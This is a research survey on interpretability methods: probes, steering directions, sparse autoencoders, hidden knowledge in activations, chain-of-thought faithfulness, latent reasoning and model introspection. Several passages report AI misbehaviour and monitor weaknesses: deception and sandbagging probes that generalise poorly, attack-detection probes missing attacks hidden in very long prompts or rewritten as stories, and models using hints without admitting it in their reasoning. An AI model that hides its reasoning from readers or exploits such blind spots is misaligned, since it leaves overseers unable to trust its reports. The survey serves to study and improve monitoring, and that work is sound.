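Even when a network uses a property, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a state has the form (c + n, n), where c is 1 for a favourable film review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and n depends on the kind of film. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives c exactly. Its direction is (1, −1), although the second number has nothing to do with whether the review is favourable. The average difference between the states for favourable and unfavourable reviews is (1, 0). Moving a state along (1, 0) changes only c, while moving it along the probe's direction also changes n.

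In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two kinds of direction, and many in between, in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They adjusted the strength of each push so that all pushes disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So the network may still use a property even if pushing along the probe's direction has little effect.

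### Information that the probe misses

A linear probe can also fail to recover a property that is present and important. For example, it can't detect whether two coordinates have the same sign. In the transformer trained on the random-random-XOR process, a linear map couldn't recover the beliefs well from any single layer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both kinds of mistake in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions that showed the objects, yet replacing the activations there changed the model's answer. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

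Researchers who don't know what to look for often keep only the principal components, the directions in which states vary most. This assumes that whatever varies most is most important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), using small networks that answered two unrelated questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

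In *Representation biases* by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), networks answered an easy question and a hard one perfectly on new data. According to the paper's figures, the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard answer only about 5 per cent. With only the two largest principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

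A tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in distance, and the next layer can compensate with larger weights. Pushing the state along the small signal, the average difference between "odd" and "even", reversed the hard answer without changing the easy one, and it took a smaller push than reversing the easy answer did. A linear probe trained on the hard question should find the answer, because the network's own last step is linear. Someone who looks only at the main components, assuming that nothing else matters, could miss it.

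Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias partly to the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, and these spread it over more dimensions. Some image networks showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour although colour is easier to learn.

Variance also affects the method Laakso and Cottrell used, which compares networks by the distances between their activations. Two networks that had learned the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones.

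### Summaries that fail on new data

A summary that leaves out weak signals may still predict behaviour on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replaced the network's original vectors with such summaries and checked whether its answers stayed the same.

They first trained two-layer transformers to close brackets. After "{ [ ] (", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")", because "(" is the latest bracket still open. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were perfect on familiar nesting patterns, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75 per cent accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

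The second layer finds the open bracket by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to find the directions in which the keys and queries varied most, then discarded the other directions. With four dimensions left, the network almost always gave the same answer as the original on familiar patterns. Its answers differed considerably more often on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. A version with eight dimensions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right.

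They also grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, which directly tests a readout that gives only a region. This readout had the same weakness. It predicted the network's answers well on familiar patterns but less well on new ones.

Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to the highest-scoring position, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on deep nesting. Anyone judging the original by this version would expect it to make fewer mistakes than it does.

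In a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java code, then reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16. This changed predictions most where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For the most affected head, the simplified network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of such characters in Java, and on as few as 61 per cent in programming languages it had not been trained on. These figures count only characters that the original predicted correctly. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

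The researchers changed the state and observed the answers, which gives stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, although the networks were small. Fitting the summary to more varied inputs might help, but the summary would still favour whatever varies most in those inputs.

### How well probes generalise now

Probes that monitor language models can fail in the same way. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe to recognise deception in role-playing by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets, including one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

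| Test | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column shows that the activations contained the information, so the first probe had learned the wrong direction. When Yoo and Skapars restricted it to about 15 well-chosen principal components, it reached 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. But they needed labelled examples from those datasets to choose the components. When a language model chose them from descriptions alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

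A probe can also fail because the text is long. The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks but 99.13 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, most of them over 900,000 tokens. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the attack's score. If 1,000 tokens of an attack score 10 each and the other 899,000 score 0, the prompt scores about 0.01. A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result can recover the information that the full average hides. It missed 3.03 per cent of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

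Probes can still work on models derived from the one they were trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models, then applied the probes unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model built from each. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC fell by at most 0.015. Directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82. However, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they partly detect alarming language.

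How well a probe generalises also depends on the property it detects. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical work across different grammatical phenomena, though they are on average 7 to 14 per cent more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well a learner writes generalised poorly. Their agreement with the correct ratings fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on new collections of texts, only 0.043 above a simple baseline.

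### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of scores at once and needs no labels. It is a small network that turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(Ex + e),  x̂ = Df + d.

E and D are matrices, e and d are vectors, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared distance between x and the rebuilt x̂ and penalizes using many features, so only a few are active at a time. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B with 16,384 features, of which a typical activation uses about 10 to 20. Identifying 15 active features takes about 170 bits, ten times what one word from Qwen2's vocabulary can convey, and recording their strengths takes more.

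People usually read these numbers through short labels, which a language model writes after looking at the texts that activate each feature most. Karne tested whether features with labels about meaning respond to the same sentence in another language. The features missed a Serbian version up to four times as often as an English paraphrase, and missed Serbian in Cyrillic letters up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne had selected features that responded to both English and Russian. Even so, an auditor can't tell from a label such as "violent content" where the feature stops working.

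The activation an autoencoder rebuilds also differs from the original. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* summarises two studies from 2024 of how much this matters. Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with rebuilt ones changed the model's next-word probabilities more than moving the activations equally far in a random direction, which suggested that autoencoders lose something the model depends on. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim then compared the errors with more realistic disturbances and found that they were not unusually harmful. The later comparison is fairer, because random disturbances have especially little effect on models. But even when the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations is small, something important may be missing. Lampinen and colleagues warn that training to minimise this distance favours features with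 high variance.

### Activations built from autoencoder parts

The artificial activations that lacked plateaus in GPT-2 small were built to test whether an activation is just a collection of separate features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* describes two ways of building them. The simpler method took a real activation and replaced each active feature with another about equally common one, keeping the original strengths. The more careful method also chose features that overlapped with the strongest feature about as much as the original ones did.

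The researchers first pushed real activations towards targets in steps of equal length and recorded the step at which the final layer's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random ones. It was step 50 for targets built by the simpler method and step 43 for those built by the careful method, almost the same as for real targets.

They then looked for plateaus by pushing the built activations in random directions. The output changed about as soon for the carefully built activations as for random points, and even sooner for the simply built ones. Errors in rebuilding activations explained little of the difference between built and real activations, so the rest probably comes from how features combine.

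The same experiments show a problem with measuring plateaus by KL divergence, as earlier work usually did. KL divergence stays flat and then jumps even when the researchers change the last layer's state directly, with no later layers to counteract the change. They therefore relied on distances between final states. These distances rose steadily from the start, though more slowly than at the jump, so the plateaus in GPT-2 slope a little.

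### When one number is enough

Sadeghi and Becker note that if the activations for two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread in every direction, the best linear probe, which reads a single direction, separates the classes as well as any score computed from the full state. Real activations may not meet this condition.

Probes also need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. The windowed probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model checking the same prompts. Its weighted error rate was 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini checked only the 8 per cent of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error rate was lower than that of either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. However, they are worse at catching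 disguised attacks. The windowed probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A probe can be more accurate than the model's output. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies cases in which a model mixes up which obligation in its prompt belongs to whom. A probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even with unfamiliar names, unfamiliar filler text or more distracting material. When the probe's reading disagreed with the model's answer, pushing the activation towards the probe's reading raised accuracy in all eight models tried, so the correct answer was still in the state when the model chose the wrong word.

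Probes work better on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032 over earlier probes. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but they chose with hindsight, whereas someone monitoring a model would have to know beforehand which kind of deception to expect.

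## How much of the internal state do a model's sentences reveal?

A probe can sometimes detect an error that the model's answer doesn't show. Churchland similarly claimed that a person's sentence conveys only a small part of the state behind it. Researchers can test this claim in language models by recording the internal state and comparing predictions made from it with predictions made from the text. Anyone who has the weights and the full transcript can recompute the state, so the useful comparison is with a person or program that only reads the text.

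### Correct answers that models don't give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four Mistral and Llama models answer questions from ten datasets, then trained linear probes to predict which answers were correct. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In one Mistral model, a probe at this position reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics. The best methods based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.75 and 0.71.

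They also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. But the probes rarely beat the output probabilities on datasets they had not been trained on, except when the tasks needed similar skills.

A probe that detects errors may only have learned to recognise uncertainty. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared answers to the same question. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact as

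K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

Any method of scoring answers gives a value of K. The researchers call knowledge hidden if a score computed from internal states gives a higher K than every score computed from output probabilities.

For example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. They compared each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when the score was the probability that Gemma would write the answer, in five when Gemma was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the score came from a linear probe.

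Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For about 7 per cent of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

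This is good evidence that the answers leave out some of what the states contain. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions but used the output scores without any training. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) similarly reports that probes for the right option were more accurate than the models' own choices.

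### Where the information gets lost

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, allowing only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" every time, so its answers contained no information about which conclusions were valid.

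| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model's "YES" logit always exceeded its "NO" logit, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Answering "YES" only above a certain margin raised accuracy to 81 per cent, and so did showing the model four worked examples. The 8B model's problem was different: 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". In both models, most of the information missing from the replies had reached the logits and was lost only in the final choice of words.

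Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their conclusion is convincing for their task, but a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to one question. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change that ranking.

Irrelevant information also disappears gradually. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene, including the background objects. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. A longer list of logits also revealed the sphere's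 size and material, which the question had not mentioned.

### What written reasoning omits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a reader much more evidence than the answer alone. To test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a claim that a colleague got a certain result. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently used hints without mentioning them.

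Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39 per cent of the answers that the hint had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, described their reasoning much more faithfully than ordinary models did. But that study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which encouraged the models to agree with the user, so other hints might give a different result.

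*CRoS* (2026) describes a question that came with metadata giving a wrong answer and labeling it as peer-reviewed. A model that had answered correctly without the metadata switched to the wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the metadata. Another model, whose training was designed to make its reasoning affect its answers, also switched but said that it had seen the metadata. Mentioning the metadata takes only a few words, so this kind of omission is not due to words having fewer dimensions than activations.

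Models also leave things out of their reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and giving reasoning to support each answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases where the reasoning contains no false explanation but still doesn't let a reader predict what the model will do.

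Models that behave similarly can produce very different reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks in which models should have followed a source document but often departed from it. In 65.1 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet described the source as misinformation in its reasoning before departing from it. GPT-4o usually discussed the document's structure in its reasoning and gave no sign of the departure. A reader who knew the instructions could have noticed the problem in Claude's reasoning, but not in GPT-4o's.

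### When the reasoning comes after the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reveals it. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the activations for the reasoning so far. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text of that reasoning and reported whether it indicated an answer yet.

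On MMLU, a broad test mostly of factual recall, the probes were accurate from the start, long before Gemini could identify an answer. On one history question, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved along with Gemini, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The text was therefore a better guide to the state when the model needed the reasoning to find the answer.

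The MMLU gap overstates what a good reader would miss. Gemini's instructions discouraged it from solving the question on its own and told it to reply "N/A" until the text indicated a choice. A strong model allowed to solve the questions would probably have predicted many of DeepSeek-R1's answers from the questions alone.

On other problems, the model can't reach the answer without the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its solutions to 200 school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. After the first step, the model could give fewer than 4 per cent of the correct answers, and its accuracy rose gradually with each further step.

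A long transcript can therefore reveal far more than one sentence. Each token can convey up to 17.2 bits, so 1,000 tokens could convey more than the smallest Qwen2 model's final state can hold. Real text conveys much less because it is predictable, but a long transcript shows intermediate results and changes of mind that a short answer leaves out. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, signs of reconsideration were about half as common per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, so they give a reader some evidence of the model's uncertainty.

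### Reasoning in vectors

If words lose useful information, a model might reason better without them. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), using a method called Coconut. The model takes its own final hidden state as its next input, instead of choosing a word and using that word's vector. It can repeat this several times before it returns to writing words.

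A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a word commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues found that reasoning in vectors, a method they call Coconut, let the model explore alternatives in parallel. In their tests, Coconut beat written reasoning on logic problems that require a lot of searching but did worse on school mathematics.

A later method, CODI, trains a model to match its hidden states at certain steps to those of a model that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies both methods in models with up to 4 billion weights.

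Coconut's success on search problems suggests that choosing a word can discard information that the model could have used. But Coconut also requires different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a word. An ordinary transformer can also use information in its cache after it chooses a word. When a model reasons in vectors, a reader no longer sees the intermediate steps.

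### Can models report their own states?

A model might reveal more of its state if asked about it directly. To check such reports, researchers need to know what the state contains, so they put something there themselves. In experiments published in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an "injected thought".

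When researchers injected a vector for "algorithms" into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought and named the concept. At the best layer and strength, it detected and named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time. It never reported an injected thought when there was none, although some models trained only to be helpful did. If the vector was too strong, the concept took over the model's output. When researchers injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything and corrected itself only after it had begun to write about the concept, so it may have been responding to its own words.

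Only a "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore informative. If half of the trials include an injection and the model detects 20 per cent of the injections with no false alarms, 44 per cent of its "no" answers are wrong.

Researchers have found similar abilities in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. It traces detection to features that respond to a disturbance and suppress the features that produce "no" by default. Models trained only to predict text lack this mechanism. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection was active only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed earlier text, not while it wrote. The model could still detect the injection, so detection doesn't depend on finding the concept in its own output.

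*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that models can detect that a concept has been injected without identifying which one. It tested 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, in over 61,000 trials with a Qwen model and 26,000 with a Llama model. Its analysis separates reports that name the right concept from those that name a wrong one or none. All these experiments use artificial vectors, so they don't show that a model can accurately describe the states behind its ordinary answers.

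### Decoders that describe activations

Another approach is to train a separate model to put activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends earlier work on narrow tasks to a decoder that can answer any question about another model's activations. In the usual design, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains, the decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, each filled with one recorded activation. Fine-tuning on questions with known answers then teaches the copy to describe the activations.

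Researchers check a decoder by testing it on tasks unlike those in its training. They also need to check that its answers couldn't have come from the original prompt alone, since activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared decoders' descriptions with what a model could learn from the prompt, and found that on some tasks the descriptions added nothing. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that the decoder has recovered what the model did with the prompt.

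Decoders can miss a concept that is present in the activation, or describe one that isn't there. Their stated confidence poorly predicts which answers are right, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree reduces invented descriptions.

A decoder's sentence is another low-dimensional readout, because many different activations lead to the same sentence. What the sentence includes depends on the question, so asking more questions can recover more of the state. Unlike a projection, which only leaves information out, a decoder can also add claims from its own training.

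### Is the state a better predictor than the text?

A probe shows that internal states hold information missing from the text only if it predicts more accurately than a good reader of the same text. Most recent comparisons test predictions of whether a model's answer will be correct, and the advantage of internal states is usually small.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own states, and the others used the states of different models that had read the same question. Overall, the model's own states gave no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on 75 to 80 per cent of questions, so a probe trained on another model's states could do well by predicting whether that other model would be right.

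The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, the model's own states now had an advantage, with an AUROC about 0.015 to 0.034 higher for the three main models, but they had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem itself, while whether a model has learned a fact depends on the model.

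In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by fine-tuning whole models instead of probes. After training, Llama 3 70B was 77.6 per cent accurate at predicting whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2 per cent accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen was better than Llama at classifying them as right or wrong, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

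Hidden states add even less when the error detector is given more of the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. In the recall task, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model, so there was little room to improve. The gain on multiple-choice questions might shrink with a detector that analysed text better, because this one mainly counted words and strings of letters.

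*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. It also argues against expecting more, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so the state need not contain that information.

When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were easy to see.

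Other evidence favours probes over reading the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 60 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for programs that read only the text. But those programs used word counts, short phrases or general-purpose sentence embeddings, and a large language model given the same text might have done much better. The probes also predicted a property of the request, not what the model would do next.

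*Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of what Qwen3-8B did. Interpretability tools did not improve the explanations, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first.

In one of the fairest comparisons, Kirin (2026, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*) recorded a looped model's states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic problems, using only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on these states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Part of the probe's success came from detecting hard questions. On a second set of questions, simple facts about the question, combined with token confidence, predicted correctness about as well as the states did.

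Question difficulty didn't fully explain the probe's success, because the probe also scored the correct one of two answers to the same question higher 74 per cent of the time. But a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the information was in the text and available to a model trained to find it. More text helped further, and once the model had finished several answers to a question, adding the early probe to a measure of their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about whether to trust the result.
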